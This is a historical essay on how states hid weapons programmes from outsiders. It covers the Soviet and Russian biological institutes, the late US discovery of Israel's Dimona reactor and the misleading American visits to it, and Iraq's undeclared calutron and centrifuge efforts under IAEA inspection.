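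Russia denies having or developing biological weapons, as NTI's *Russia Biological Overview* notes. The unclassified American report does not publish enough evidence for an outsider to decide whether this is true. It emphasises the renovation of the old virus institute at Zagorsk, now Sergiyev Posad. NTI's *Risky Business* describes satellite images of extensive new construction there that is consistent with a high-security laboratory, and quotes the site's commander as calling it the backbone of Russia's biological defence. Such a laboratory could be used for either defence or weapons work. The U.S. Treasury Department lists the institutes at Sergiyev Posad, Kirov and Yekaterinburg (formerly Sverdlovsk) in its sanctions as parts of a single organisation. These are the same three military institutes that existed before Biopreparat.

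In the autumn of 2026, the death of a single worker from pneumonia at a Russian anti-plague institute raised the same questions as Sverdlovsk. Some of these institutes had supported the Soviet weapons programme alongside their public health work. *Russia says lab worker didn't die of plague* (Young, 2026) reports that Russia denied she had caught plague in a laboratory accident, but that officials had at first monitored nearly 200 of her contacts and the World Health Organization asked why. *State Department requests additional information from Moscow on plague* (Knox, 2026) reported on 7 October that the US government had also sent Moscow a formal request for information. By then, neither the World Health Organization nor the US government had established what killed her.

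## How Israel's Dimona reactor was recognised late and inspected without result

Unlike the Soviet Union, which hid its germ weapons from adversaries, Israel hid its reactor mainly from the United States, a friendly government that gave it aid. According to Cohen and Burr, the United States posed the greatest threat to the project because it had opposed the spread of nuclear weapons since 1946 and was promoting international safeguards.

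### The suppliers

Israel first sought help from the United States. In July 1955 it became the second country to join Atoms for Peace, a US programme for sharing civilian nuclear technology. Ernst David Bergmann, the chairman of Israel's atomic energy commission, then asked for ten tons of heavy water and help with a 10-megawatt natural-uranium reactor. The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) replied in September 1956 that a reactor able to make plutonium would need stricter safeguards, and Israel did not pursue the request.

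Israel accepted a one-megawatt research reactor from an American company, AMF Atomics. The reactor started up at Soreq in June 1960 with a public ceremony. Cohen and Burr think that by 1958 the Israelis also intended it as camouflage for the large one at Dimona.

France agreed in principle in September 1956 to sell Israel a small research reactor. A month later British, French and Israeli leaders met secretly at Sèvres to plan their attack on Egypt, and the reactor sale, a side issue at the meeting, won top-level approval. During the Suez campaign, the Soviet Union made nuclear threats against all three countries. France became more determined to have its own bomb, and willing to help Israel get one. By the time Peres signed the final agreement in October 1957, the planned small reactor had become a plutonium producer of about the same order as G-1, a French military reactor at Marcoule.

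Very few people on either side knew of the agreement's second secret, a reprocessing plant that the French firm Saint-Gobain was to supply. Israel built it underground, six storeys deep. *How Israel Built a Nuclear Program Right Under the Americans' Noses* (Cohen and Burr, 2021) cites the French journalist Pierre Péan, who found that the agreement between the two governments allowed the plant only tacitly. An outsider who obtained the text might therefore still have missed the plant.

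Israel also needed about 20 tons of heavy water, and the only available producer outside the United States was the Norwegian company Norsk Hydro. Noratom, a state-backed Norwegian firm, had earlier sold heavy water to Britain, which now had more than it wanted. In February 1959 Noratom agreed to buy the surplus back and sell it to Israel. The water went straight from Britain to Israel, so Noratom did not have to apply for a Norwegian export licence. Israel promised to use the water peacefully and accepted an inspection clause. Some British officials wanted to tell the US government, but the British government never did.

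### The clues of 1958 and 1959

Israel began digging at Dimona in about 1958. Dino Brugioni, who worked at the CIA's photographic centre, later said that U-2 spy planes photographed the excavation in the first half of that year and that analysts marked it as a probable nuclear site.

Other clues came from conversations. In March 1958 the State Department noticed a Jerusalem Post report on French-Israeli atomic cooperation and asked its embassy in Tel Aviv to investigate. An embassy official questioned Bergmann in April. Bergmann replied that the French minister quoted in the newspaper "did not know what he was talking about", and that France only shared unpublished reports and trained students. But he also mentioned plans for an "experimental" reactor within two or two and a half years.

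American analysts assumed he meant Soreq. The State Department then filed the embassy's report under research and development instead of atomic energy, where a nuclear specialist would have looked for it.

In mid-1959 a secret source reported on the site in the Negev. Analysts discounted the report because other claims in it were demonstrably untrue. That June the Norwegian foreign ministry told William Fullerton, an AEC official, about the sale of heavy water. The US embassy in Oslo sent a record of the conversation to the State Department, where only mid-level officials saw it at first. It did not reach senior officials or the CIA until December 1960, by which time the CIA had learned of the sale independently.

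The heavy water was perhaps the most useful of these clues, because the reactor at Soreq used ordinary water. Anyone who knew about both the purchase and Bergmann's remark could have worked out that Israel was planning a different reactor, but the people who heard about the purchase were not the ones who had misread the remark.

Much is known about these mistakes because the US Intelligence Board, which brought the agencies together, ordered a post-mortem on 13 December 1960. The Joint Atomic Energy Intelligence Committee's *Postmortem* (1961), dated 31 January, blamed poor communication and analysis, not a lack of evidence. According to the National Security Archive's *Dimona Revealed*, the committee found that parts of the intelligence agencies had held information since April 1958 that could have alerted them to what Israel intended. It thought the agencies could have seen through the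 deception at least a year earlier.

### The cover stories

Americans in Israel also saw the building site and asked what it was. Murat Williams, who had just left his post as deputy head of the embassy, listed the answers in *A Catalogue of Replies Regarding the Reactor* (1961). He thought the first was the most honest. In about October 1959, Jack Haggerty, who ran the American aid mission, asked an Israeli official about the construction. The official said it was a military installation and suggested that the American military attaché ask the Israeli army. Haggerty apparently forgot the conversation.

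In May 1960 an Israeli finance ministry official, probably Addy Cohen, told American aid staff during a flight that the Dimona site was a textile plant. Cohen gave the same answer in September, when Ambassador Ogden Reid or a member of his party asked about the site during a helicopter flight. In December, after the reactor had been exposed, Cohen told Williams that he had said so "because that was our story at the time".

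Cohen remembered it differently in 2015, when he was 87. He said Reid's question had surprised him and he had made up an answer on the spot, thinking of an architect in his wife's family who had designed a real textile plant at Dimona. The flight in May makes it hard to believe that he improvised the story in September, and one embassy telegram dates his first use of it to February. He may have improvised it once and then kept using it.

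In August and September 1960, the Israeli officers who handled relations with foreign attachés told American officers three times that the site was a metallurgical research installation, and once also mentioned meteorology. Another branch of the Israeli government was giving the embassy a different explanation in the same weeks. The American naval attaché came closer to the truth. He had heard of a reactor, but was looking south-west of Beersheba, and Dimona is to the south-east. He found the town of Beit Eshel on his map and requested permission to visit the reactor there. The Israelis replied, correctly, that Beit Eshel had no reactor.

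These stories only had to convince people who saw the site briefly and did not compare what they had been told. By late 1960 the reactor's dome was plainly visible, so the stories could not fool anyone who had a good photograph.

### How the agencies worked it out

The decoy reactor at Soreq helped to expose the real project. In late July 1960, an American who worked for AMF Atomics told the US embassy about Dimona. He had heard about it from Daniel Kimhi, the director of an Israeli oil company. Kimhi described a gas-cooled reactor that would generate 60 megawatts of electricity, and said that work had been going on for about two years and would take two more.

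The embassy's report of 2 August took several weeks to reach the atomic specialists in Washington. The CIA then drew up questions, including whether Israel was also building a separation plant, and the State Department sent them out in October with only routine priority. In Paris, a member of the French atomic energy commission flatly told the AEC's representative that the French commission was not helping Israel to build a power reactor. This was strictly true, because Dimona was not designed to produce electricity.

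Another visitor gave the agencies much of the information they still lacked. Henry Gomberg, a professor of nuclear engineering at the University of Michigan, went to Israel that autumn to advise on training. He noticed that the training programme was far too large for the nuclear projects Israel had announced. At the Weizmann Institute, a research centre, someone mentioned, to his guide's dismay, that staff in one laboratory expected to handle grams of plutonium. Gomberg concluded that Israel was secretly building a reactor that could make weapons-grade plutonium. He spoke to the AEC's representative in Paris on 25 November and to officials in Washington on 1 December.

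Specialists were also studying photographs taken by American and British attachés. The Atomic Energy Commission's *Israeli Reactor Site Near Beersheba* (1960), which used information up to 7 December, shows that estimates of the reactor's type and start date depended on identifying a few objects. The photographs showed two construction areas about 1,500 feet apart, one containing the dome and the other a tall cylinder. If the cylinder was an unfinished exhaust stack, it probably belonged to an air-cooled reactor like the one at Marcoule, and the Israeli reactor could start up by mid-1961. If it was a water tank, the main reactor was probably under the dome and would take longer.

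The analysts described four possible reactors. The smallest was a research reactor of 15 megawatts of heat, roughly what Bergmann was now describing, which would make 4 kilograms of plutonium a year. The largest was a gas-cooled reactor like Kimhi's, which would need 200 to 300 megawatts of heat to generate 60 megawatts of electricity and would make 60 to 90 kilograms of plutonium a year. They thought the most likely was a heavy-water reactor of 100 megawatts of heat, which would make about 30 kilograms.

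They were right that the reactor used heavy water, but they rejected Bergmann's figure partly because they had seen high-voltage power lines that seemed too large for a research reactor. Americans who visited in 1961 learned that the electrical station there also supplied the town of Dimona, the Dead Sea works and a copper works, so the lines were weaker evidence than they had seemed. The visitors also found that the water tower was finished and the exhaust stack had barely risen above the ground, so the unidentified cylinder was presumably the water tower.

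### The exposure in December 1960

On 2 December, a day after Gomberg's interview in Washington, the Joint Atomic Energy Intelligence Committee issued the report that identified a plutonium separation plant at the site. Cohen and Burr (2025), in *How Israel Deceived the U.S. and Built the Bomb*, note that the committee did not explain how it knew. Six days later, all the agencies approved the estimate, which listed research and electricity as other possible purposes of the complex. Censors have removed its passage on plutonium extraction, so it is unclear whether the estimate repeated the committee's finding.

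Officials at the top of the government knew of the finding. On 19 December President Dwight Eisenhower discussed Dimona with his advisers. When his science adviser doubted that there was a separation plant, the AEC's chairman, John McCone, replied that his staff believed there was one and that it would make no sense for the Israelis to do only part of the job. Cohen and Burr cannot explain why later estimates left out the finding, but suggest that perhaps only a few people ever knew of it. If so, American secrecy about the finding helped Israel hide what it was doing.

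By then London newspapers had reported an Israeli bomb project. On 9 December officials secretly briefed the congressional committee on atomic energy, whose members had hurried back to Washington. The Washington Post and the New York Times then published stories based partly on leaks from McCone. The Post reported that the reactor could give Israel a bomb within perhaps five years, according to JTA's *Report on Israel's Ability to Produce an Atomic Bomb Is Denied*. JTA's *Israel Considers Report Flattering, but Grossly Exaggerated* (1960) reported that Bergmann called such reports "very flattering" but "grossly exaggerated" and said that Israeli industry was not capable of the task.

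The French were more open in private. On 16 December their foreign minister, Maurice Couve de Murville, told the US secretary of state, Christian Herter, that France had helped build a copy of the Marcoule plant and would take back any plutonium. When Herter asked who had paid, Couve de Murville said he assumed the money came from the United States. Herter took this to mean aid or charitable donations that Israel had diverted.

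On 21 December Ben-Gurion told Israel's parliament that the country was building a research reactor for industry, agriculture, health and science. Three days later he gave Reid the same account and complained about how freely Americans talked. He explained the secrecy by saying that Arab states might boycott the companies involved. In January he said Israel had no plans to produce nuclear weapons. He would not accept international inspectors "until all reactors are treated as equals", but said scientists from friendly countries might visit.

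Addy Cohen, an official in his government, departed from this position in late December. He admitted to American officials that Israel had been "misbehaving a little", and gave them the impression that it would eventually use the reactor for weapons, to deter an Arab attack.

### Whether senior officials looked away

The post-mortem describes ordinary mistakes, but some insiders suspected that officials had ignored the evidence on purpose. According to Brugioni, the head of the photographic centre showed the 1958 pictures to Eisenhower and to Lewis Strauss, who then chaired the AEC. Neither man reacted, and Brugioni and his chief came to think that Eisenhower wanted Israel to have the bomb. John Hadden, the CIA's station chief in Tel Aviv from 1964 to 1968, believed that colleagues who sympathised with Israel had withheld information. Hogan (2010) goes further, arguing in *Democracy, Duplicity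 and Dimona* that Western governments helped to conceal the programme.

The surviving papers give this view limited support. Large organisations often misfile despatches, let memoranda stall in the middle ranks and dismiss reports because of other errors in them, all without any conspiracy. Herter and his colleagues also acted as though they had been surprised, confronting the Israeli ambassador with photographs, questioning the French and alerting the British.

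The photographs from 1958 are harder to explain. The released version of the post-mortem does not mention the U-2. It was classified only "secret", so it may omit the most sensitive material, and a fuller version may exist. Brugioni gave his account from memory decades later, and the president's silence over a picture of an excavation in the desert could mean many things, so it remains unclear whether Eisenhower knew.

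Reluctance after the discovery is much better documented. Officials complained to one another that Israel had duped them, but they had only weeks left in office and did not want a public quarrel. The State Department told its diplomats at the IAEA in Vienna to promote calm and not to cast doubt on Israel's assurances.

### Whether an earlier discovery would have stopped the project

Cohen and Burr claim that discovery a year or two earlier might have ended Dimona, but this depends on whether Washington would have acted on the knowledge. The best reason to believe them is that Israel needed heavy water. In mid-1958 Norway had not yet agreed to sell it, the Norwegian foreign ministry was insisting on safeguards, and the only alternative supplier was the United States. Eisenhower had also shown that he could be tough with Israel when he pressed it to withdraw from the Sinai in 1957. The National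 Security Archive suggests that in the late 1950s Israel might even have given up the project in return for an American security guarantee, but nobody explored this option.

Events after December 1960 count against the claim, because Dimona was still vulnerable then. In May 1961 the tank for the reactor's fuel and heavy water was still at least a year from delivery. The reactor did not start up until about the end of 1963, and Israel did not finish the separation plant until about 1965. The United States therefore had several years to apply pressure. Eisenhower's officials considered withholding economic aid but apparently never did. President John F. Kennedy, who pushed hardest, obtained visits by American scientists but did not get Israel to stop work. If Brugioni is right, Eisenhower had already learned of the site in 1958 and let it continue.

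France would also have had to give way, and it was building its own bomb. Earlier discovery would probably have made the project slower, more expensive or harder to keep free of safeguards. It is much less likely that discovery would have ended the project, because no American government in these years was willing to apply the necessary pressure.

### The American visits

American scientists visited Dimona eight or nine times between 1961 and 1969 (Cohen and Burr's own counts differ). The teams' conclusions differ greatly from what historians now know about the site.

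| Visit | What the team concluded | What Israel was doing |
|---|---|---|
| May 1961 | The site was a civilian research centre | Building the reactor |
| January 1964 | A first bomb would take two or three years from a decision to build one | Running the reactor and building the separation plant |
| January 1965 | There was no near-term possibility of a weapons programme | Finishing the separation plant |
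| April 1966 | There was a "bare possibility" that the reactor had made 3 kilograms of plutonium | Starting to separate plutonium |
| April 1967 | No reprocessing plant existed or was under construction | About a month from assembling its first devices |

The first two visitors, Ulysses Staebler and J. W. Croach of the AEC, arrived at the site at about eleven in the morning on Saturday 20 May 1961, a holiday, when only guards and a few senior staff were present. Staebler and Croach (1961) reported in *Visit to Israel by U.M. Staebler and J.W. Croach, Jr* that their hosts answered questions freely but gave them no documents and forbade photographs. A public relations officer from the defence ministry accompanied them everywhere, and their hotel rooms were in his name.

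Manes Pratt, the site's director, told the visitors that Israel had considered buying power stations but found them too expensive, and that a research reactor would give its engineers similar experience at lower cost. He put the reactor's power at 26 megawatts, and the visitors judged that later changes might double it. He also described a small pilot plant for separating plutonium, which Israel wanted to test as reactor fuel.

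This disclosure was clever because it gave an innocent reason for any interest in plutonium. The pilot plant was to handle one kilogram of used fuel a day. At that rate it would have needed more than 16 years to process a single six-ton load from the reactor, so it posed little danger. In 1964, while the real separation plant was under construction underground, the Israelis said they had postponed the pilot plant indefinitely, and they showed the next team the empty space where it would have stood.

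Ben-Gurion repeated Pratt's account when he met Kennedy in New York ten days after the first visit. Kennedy wanted inspections twice a year, and in the summer of 1963 he pressed first Ben-Gurion and then the new prime minister, Levi Eshkol, to agree. Eshkol agreed only to "periodic" visits. That September he told senior ministers he feared the Americans would find the separation plant. According to a briefing reproduced by the Jewish Virtual Library, discovery would also have shown that he had lied to the American president.

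Staff at Dimona spent weeks preparing for each visit. Unnamed Israelis told the American journalist Seymour Hersh that they had even built a false control room, with instruments that gave misleading readings of the reactor's operation. Their account cannot be checked, but the hidden plant alone shows that Israel made a large effort to deceive the inspectors.

In autumn 1964 Eshkol asked to postpone the next visit until after an election in November 1965. The AEC, the CIA and the State Department calculated that a two-year gap between visits would give Israel time to build a separation plant and produce 6 to 12 kilograms of plutonium, enough for up to two test devices. Averell Harriman, a senior State Department official, called such a gap "highly dangerous". The Americans therefore insisted on a visit that winter. They proposed that the team have at least two days, full access to buildings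 and operating records, and the right to make its own measurements and trace any plutonium.

Eshkol rejected these terms as an affront to Israeli sovereignty. He said the scientists were invited guests, not inspectors. President Lyndon Johnson's government gave way. On 30 January 1965, another Saturday, three Americans spent ten hours at the site before their hosts ended the visit, and they did not see inside every building. The team included Staebler, who had accepted the Israeli account in 1961. Pratt told the team that Dimona had no approved research plan or budget for the coming year, because Israel was considering an American reactor that would desalinate seawater. Work at Dimona really had slowed, which also made the site look harmless.

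The team had been told before it left that good news about Dimona could help to reassure Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser. The State Department had suggested even the first visit as a way of "allaying international concern", according to the Jewish Virtual Library's *U.S. Scientists' Visit to Israel's Dimona Reactor* (1961). This gave the scientists' superiors a reason to welcome a favourable report, though there is no sign that it made the scientists dishonest. After the 1965 visit, the State Department agreed to postpone the next one, which took place about fifteen months later. Israel began separating plutonium between the two visits.

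The visits also rested on the false assumption that Israel had no separation plant. American analysts believed that building one would take a new political decision and about two years of work, and that they would notice. The teams therefore looked for signs that Israel was turning a civilian site to weapons work. If they had worked from the December 1960 finding, they would have searched for a plant that was part of the original design, and the empty room that Pratt's staff showed them in 1964 might have seemed less reassuring. Even then, ten hours without samples or independent measurements might not have been enough. Inspectors in Iraq later worked under formal IAEA rules and still missed secret plants.

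Robert Webber, the science attaché in Tel Aviv, thought that the scientists were wrong to discount Dimona's military potential and that Israel might be separating plutonium somewhere. American intelligence had learned that Israel was buying uranium concentrate from Argentina and had secretly hired the French company Marcel Dassault to develop a missile that could carry a nuclear warhead. When the 1965 team asked about foreign uranium, the Israelis said this was outside the scope of the visit. In 1966 the AEC acknowledged that a separation plant might be hidden at Dimona or elsewhere, and recommended that intelligence agencies watch the whole country.

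### The Israeli reports of February 1967

In February 1967 several Israelis told the US embassy that their country had finished, or was about to finish, a separation plant at Dimona. They said the reactor had been running at full capacity and that Israel could have a bomb in six to eight weeks. Some officials in Washington were inclined to be cautious about these reports, according to the Jewish Virtual Library's *Rusk Concerned About Israel's Nuclear Capability* (1967).

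Thomas Hughes, who headed the State Department's intelligence bureau, took the claims more seriously. In *Nuclear Developments*, a memorandum of 9 March, he wrote that he could neither prove nor disprove them but found them plausible. The sources were linked to an Israeli committee that campaigned against nuclear weapons. Its members, mostly professors, were biased on the subject but might have colleagues or relatives working at Dimona, so Hughes recommended cultivating them.

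He also explained that running a reactor at full power is not enough to produce weapons-grade plutonium, because the plutonium deteriorates if the fuel stays in too long. The operator has to change the fuel often, which takes a lot of uranium. Israel had reportedly bought 80 tons of uranium concentrate from Argentina that the Americans could not account for. With that supply, it could have changed the fuel often with a reasonable chance of escaping notice.

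On the plant itself, Hughes noted that the previous team had seen nothing suspicious in April 1966. But one of its members thought Israel could install a small plant within 12 to 18 months without any new construction visible from outside. It could process 100 kilograms of fuel a day, a hundred times the capacity of Pratt's pilot plant and enough for one or two bombs a year. Nearly a year had passed, so the old observations were no longer reliable.

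Hughes was more sceptical about the six to eight weeks, because he thought Israel would need about two years to design a warhead unaided. He urged that the next inspection take place without delay. A team went to Dimona in late April, but it is not known whether its members had heard of the allegations. They wrote in their preliminary report, "There is no irradiated fuel reprocessing plant in existence or under construction".

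About a month later, as war with Egypt approached, Israel assembled two or three nuclear devices with plutonium from Dimona. The sources' estimate, the claim that Hughes doubted most, had been roughly right. Israel planned to set off one device as a demonstration if the country's survival was in danger. Outsiders learned of the plan only in 2017, when a leading participant's testimony came out after his death.

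### The 1969 understanding and Mordechai Vanunu

In the following years Washington began to conclude that Israel had the bomb. President Richard Nixon met Prime Minister Golda Meir in September 1969, and they reached an understanding that the United States would tolerate Israel's weapons if Israel kept them secret. The visits to Dimona ended that year. According to Cohen and Burr, no American president since then has acknowledged the understanding or the Israeli bomb, or pressed Israel to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

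The public learned much more from Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at Dimona. In October 1986 the Sunday Times in London published his account of the site, including the underground separation plant. Israeli agents had abducted him shortly before the story appeared, and he spent 18 years in prison. Francis Perrin, who had led the French atomic energy commission when France signed the agreement, confirmed to the newspaper that the two countries had planned Dimona from the start as a complete weapons complex. The story appeared 29 years after the agreement and nearly 26 years after the American committee had correctly identified the plant.

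Foreign governments still disagreed about the size of the arsenal. According to the Wilson Center's *Desert Mystery*, East Germany's military intelligence service announced in 1988 that Israel had exactly 20 warheads ready for use at short notice. The country's other main intelligence service, the Ministry for State Security, was not convinced and remained uncertain until it ceased to exist. Israel still neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons.

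## How Iraq built undeclared plants while under inspection

IAEA inspectors visited Iraq in the 1980s under a treaty it had ratified, whereas the Americans who visited Dimona had been guests without agreed rights. The inspectors still missed Iraq's main nuclear effort for nearly ten years.

### The strike on Osirak

Iraq first asked France for a reactor that could have made enough plutonium for five to eight bombs a year. France instead agreed in 1975 to supply Osirak, a research reactor much less suited to producing plutonium. Saddam Hussein, then vice president, said publicly that the purchase was the first real step towards an Arab atomic weapon. On 7 June 1981, before the reactor had started up, eight Israeli aircraft destroyed it.

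Analysts still disagree about whether the strike delayed an Iraqi bomb. Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, put the delay at up to 15 years. Kenneth Pollack, a former White House official, thought it was just long enough to keep Saddam from having a bomb in the 1991 Gulf War. Reiter, in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, disputes both claims, mainly because the reactor would have made little plutonium. Iraqi scientists expected 2 kilograms a year, the CIA about 1, and the Israelis about 8. To produce enough for one bomb, Iraq would have had to move highly radioactive rods some 1,200 times while French technicians worked at the site every day. Reiter thinks the technicians would have noticed and France would then have stopped supplying fuel.

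Jeremy Tamsett, who defends the strike, projected that Osirak would make 25 kilograms of plutonium a year. A 70-megawatt reactor would make that much at one gram per megawatt-day, but that rule applies to reactors fuelled with natural uranium. Osirak's fuel was 93 per cent uranium-235, so it contained little of the uranium-238 that turns into plutonium. Operators would have had to add more uranium, and this type of reactor has few neutrons to spare for it. Tamsett's better argument is that the strike pushed Iraq from plutonium to enrichment, which proved very difficult, and that Iraq had no bomb by 1991.

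However, the programme lacked direction before the strike and expanded greatly after it. Saddam released Jafar Dhia Jafar, Iraq's leading nuclear physicist, from detention and later put him in charge. According to figures Reiter cites, the programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Jafar told inspectors that enrichment could not have gone ahead without the attack. In *The Osirak fallacy*, Betts finds no evidence that the strike delayed the programme.

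*Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011), which draws on new Iraqi sources, concludes that Israel's 1981 strike on the Osirak reactor triggered a covert weapons programme that had not existed before, but also forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult route. Most of the evidence fits this conclusion, although Jafar had an obvious reason to blame Israel and Iraqi scientists were already studying enrichment before 1981.

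The strike on Osirak also helped Iraq hide its nuclear program. Jafar persuaded Saddam to stay in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, saying, "Better we stay inside and learn how to deceive them." Inspectors could then confirm that the reactor was in ruins, which made the rest of the program look harmless.

### Why Iraq chose calutrons

In late 1981 Iraq chose calutrons as its main enrichment method and gaseous diffusion as its second, according to Albright's *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons* (1997). Iraqi scientists thought centrifuges were too difficult.

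A calutron bends beams of uranium ions in a magnetic field, and the radius of each ion's path depends on the square root of its mass. In Iraq's largest machines the radius was to be 1.2 metres. The radius for uranium-235 would be about 7.6 millimetres smaller than for uranium-238, so after half a circle the two beams would land about 15 millimetres apart, in separate pockets.

The method is slow. One of these machines, if it worked as designed, would have collected about 2 kilograms of uranium a month, only 14 grams of it uranium-235. Iraq therefore planned to run 70 of them at one plant, which would have collected nearly 12 kilograms of uranium-235 a year. Twenty smaller machines would have enriched this product to 93 per cent. The plant was meant to produce about 13 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium a year, roughly half of what Holdren estimates one implosion bomb needs.

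The United States used calutrons to enrich the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb and abandoned them once diffusion plants were working. An article from the Middle East Policy Council, a Washington organisation, reports that neither American nor Russian specialists expected anyone to revive such an outdated method. Intelligence agencies also assumed they would spot such a plant early because of its size and power use.

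This attitude helped Iraq in two ways. The United States had declassified much of the technology, so Iraqi engineers could study it in libraries, and international export control lists omitted the main equipment and software. A state-owned Austrian firm made many of the huge magnet poles without ever asking what they were for. It shipped half of them by truck through Turkey and the other half through Hamburg. The copper to wrap the magnets came from Finland and was made to Iraqi specifications.

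Calutrons also suited a country with little advanced industry. They have no fast-moving parts, and one machine can break down without stopping the others. The method was expensive, but that mattered little to a government that wanted a bomb. Thorne (1992), in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq*, objects to calling the method "obsolete" because computers and the magnets developed for particle accelerators had greatly improved what engineers could do with it.

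### A warning sign at CERN

André Gsponer, a physicist, says he recognised Iraq's plan in 1979 while working at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory in Geneva. Early that year, Iraqi engineers repeatedly asked his colleague Klaus Freudenreich how CERN had built a large magnet for one of its experiments. The magnet was 4.1 metres across, and the poles of Iraq's largest calutrons later measured 4.5 metres. Jafar had spent four years at CERN in the 1970s. Khidhir Hamza, a senior Iraqi nuclear scientist who later defected, said Iraq had obtained magnet design software there.

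Gsponer (2001) writes in *Iraq's calutrons* that after a Geneva newspaper published his story in 1995, several CERN scientists wrote in to reject it. Jack Steinberger, a Nobel laureate, called Gsponer's stories of military use of CERN "pure invention" and said that Jafar had had no military connections at the time.

Gsponer wrote his full report only in 1995, four years after inspectors found the calutrons, so it is hard to know how firmly he had drawn his conclusion in 1979. In 1982 he submitted a research proposal on enriching uranium with accelerators, which he says would have covered calutrons. Even a prompt warning would have been weak evidence by itself, because physicists have many innocent reasons to ask about magnets. It would have meant more to someone who knew of the unpublished American studies of the late 1970s, which concluded that a country with a secret weapons programme could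 use calutrons to turn low-enriched uranium into bomb material.

American officials also passed up a chance to watch Jafar more closely. In the early 1980s he asked, through the Harvard physicist Richard Wilson, to borrow separated isotopes from Oak Ridge for an experiment. Wilson thought an American scientist could have accompanied the isotopes and reported to any intelligence agency. The officials refused the request because they did not want to appear to be helping Iraq.

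### Tarmiya and Ash Sharqat

Iraq developed its calutrons at Tuwaitha, the nuclear research centre outside Baghdad where Osirak had stood. In April 1987 it hired a Yugoslav firm to construct the buildings for a full-scale plant at Tarmiya, north of the capital, for about $110 million. The site covered 800,000 square metres. Buried cables carried its electricity from a substation half a kilometre away, so that nobody could judge its consumption from the power lines. Iraq later told inspectors that Tarmiya made transformers, a plausible cover for a factory full of heavy electrical equipment.

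Late in 1987 Iraq also decided to build a twin of the Tarmiya plant. The site was Ash Sharqat, about 200 kilometres north-west of Baghdad. If an enemy found and bombed one plant, the other might survive. Only Iraqis worked on the second plant, so no foreign contractor could reveal it. They reused the Tarmiya plans but changed the buildings enough that the two sites did not look alike from above.

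David Kay, who led several of the first inspections after the Gulf War, thought the Iraqis understood well how foreign analysts read satellite photographs. At Tarmiya they kept security light and built no air defences, which made the plant look unimportant. At Tuwaitha they put up buildings inside other buildings. According to Reiter, Soviet KGB officers had taught them to disguise factories and hide heat sources. The United States may have helped unintentionally. During Iraq's war with Iran, it gave Baghdad satellite intelligence, from which Iraqi officers could work out what American satellites could see.

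Two plants needed twice as many trained staff as one, more than Iraq could supply. In early 1990 Iraq decided to finish Tarmiya first. By January 1991 engineers had installed eight of the 90 separators planned at Tarmiya and none at Ash Sharqat, where the buildings were 80 to 90 per cent complete.

### German help with centrifuges

In August 1987 a group led by Mahdi Obeidi, a scientist who had fallen out with Jafar, moved from Tuwaitha to a new centre at Rashdiya, on the northern edge of Baghdad. The group began working on centrifuges. Its first machine, based on American designs from the 1930s and 1940s, vibrated badly and leaked.

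The group then approached H+H Metalform, a German company that was already helping Iraq to make missiles. The company was expert in high-strength steel tubes for rockets, which are similar to centrifuge rotors, so its centrifuge work looked much like its missile work. In August 1988 H+H brought two German centrifuge experts, Bruno Stemmler and Walter Busse, to Baghdad with secret design drawings. A third German, Karl-Heinz Schaab, later supplied carbon-fibre rotors and about 90 secret technical reports.

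In the second half of 1989, about 20 Iraqis took courses in welding and vacuum technology at Interatom, a German firm that built centrifuge plants. They slipped into closed areas and copied the dimensions of the pipes and valves. Interatom cancelled the next round of courses because the West German government had become suspicious.

According to the Wisconsin Project, one centrifuge with a carbon-fibre rotor achieved 1.9 separative work units a year in 1990. Iraq hoped to have a thousand such machines running in 1994. Together they would provide 1,900 units a year. At about 202 units per kilogram, that is enough for 9.4 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium a year, close to Iraq's stated goal of 10.

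### How Iraq disguised its purchases

Iraqi buyers said their orders were for dairies, vehicle factories or oil refineries. They split large orders into harmless-looking parts, or bought machine tools and made the parts in Iraq. They also paid middlemen to falsify the papers that name a product's final user. Some companies gave technology away without knowing it. For several years Iraq negotiated with a French supplier over a chemical enrichment process, each time saying it needed a little more data to decide. Once it had nearly all the data, it said the price was too high and began developing the process itself.

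These methods worked less well for specialised equipment. Swiss and German customs officers stopped machines for making centrifuge parts, and the authorities caught Iraqi agents trying to smuggle electrical components for detonators out of California. The Middle East Policy Council reports that British intelligence knew one shipment of magnets was for the nuclear programme and let it through, hoping to learn which enrichment method Iraq was using.

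Foreign governments suspected Iraq's centrifuge programme but missed its larger calutron programme, because centrifuge parts were on control lists and attracted attention, unlike calutron parts. When the IAEA was preparing its first inspection after the war, governments gave it information that pointed to centrifuges.

### What the inspectors saw at Tuwaitha

IAEA inspectors visited Tuwaitha twice a year throughout this period. They checked two reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a store, which together took up little more than a quarter of the site. Iraq did most of its secret development work elsewhere on the site. Dimitri Perricos led the first inspection after the war. The Washington Institute, a US think tank, quotes him as saying that his team found "a whole, new area of Tuwaitha" that inspectors had never entered.

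Hamza said that Iraqi escorts led the inspectors along fixed routes that avoided the secret buildings, and that staff rehearsed their answers for days. An Iraqi physicist had also served as an IAEA inspector and could explain how the agency worked. However, Albright, who once wrote an article with Hamza, came to believe that Hamza exaggerated his experiences in Iraq. Even without elaborate deception, the inspectors would probably have missed the work, because nobody expected them to look for it.

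Baute (2004), in *Timeline Iraq*, explains that governments assumed treaty members would keep their promises, so the IAEA only had to verify the material and installations that each state declared. The rules did not require this narrow approach. The University of Melbourne's *Fixing the blind spot in nuclear inspections* reports that South Africa proposed limiting inspections to declared material when governments negotiated the model safeguards agreement in the early 1970s, and the others rejected the idea. The IAEA's practice still gradually moved toward that limit. Inspectors had no routine for asking to enter an undeclared building, and without satellite pictures or tips from governments, they had little reason to pick one.

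Iraq also secretly made plutonium in a reactor that inspectors checked. Between 1989 and early 1990 it put home-made uranium elements into its Soviet-supplied research reactor and removed them before inspections. The six grams of plutonium it produced were less than a thousandth of what a bomb needs, but twice-yearly inspections had left enough time to make it. In July 1991 Iraq admitted to having nearly 400 tonnes of unreported natural uranium. It had bought some from Brazil, Niger and Portugal and extracted some from its own phosphate ore.

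### The crash programme

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, long before either enrichment programme could produce enough enriched uranium for a bomb. Within weeks its leaders ordered scientists to build one from reactor fuel that the IAEA was inspecting. The fuel contained about 41 kilograms of uranium-235. The scientists were to extract the enriched uranium, enrich part of it further and finish a weapon within six months.

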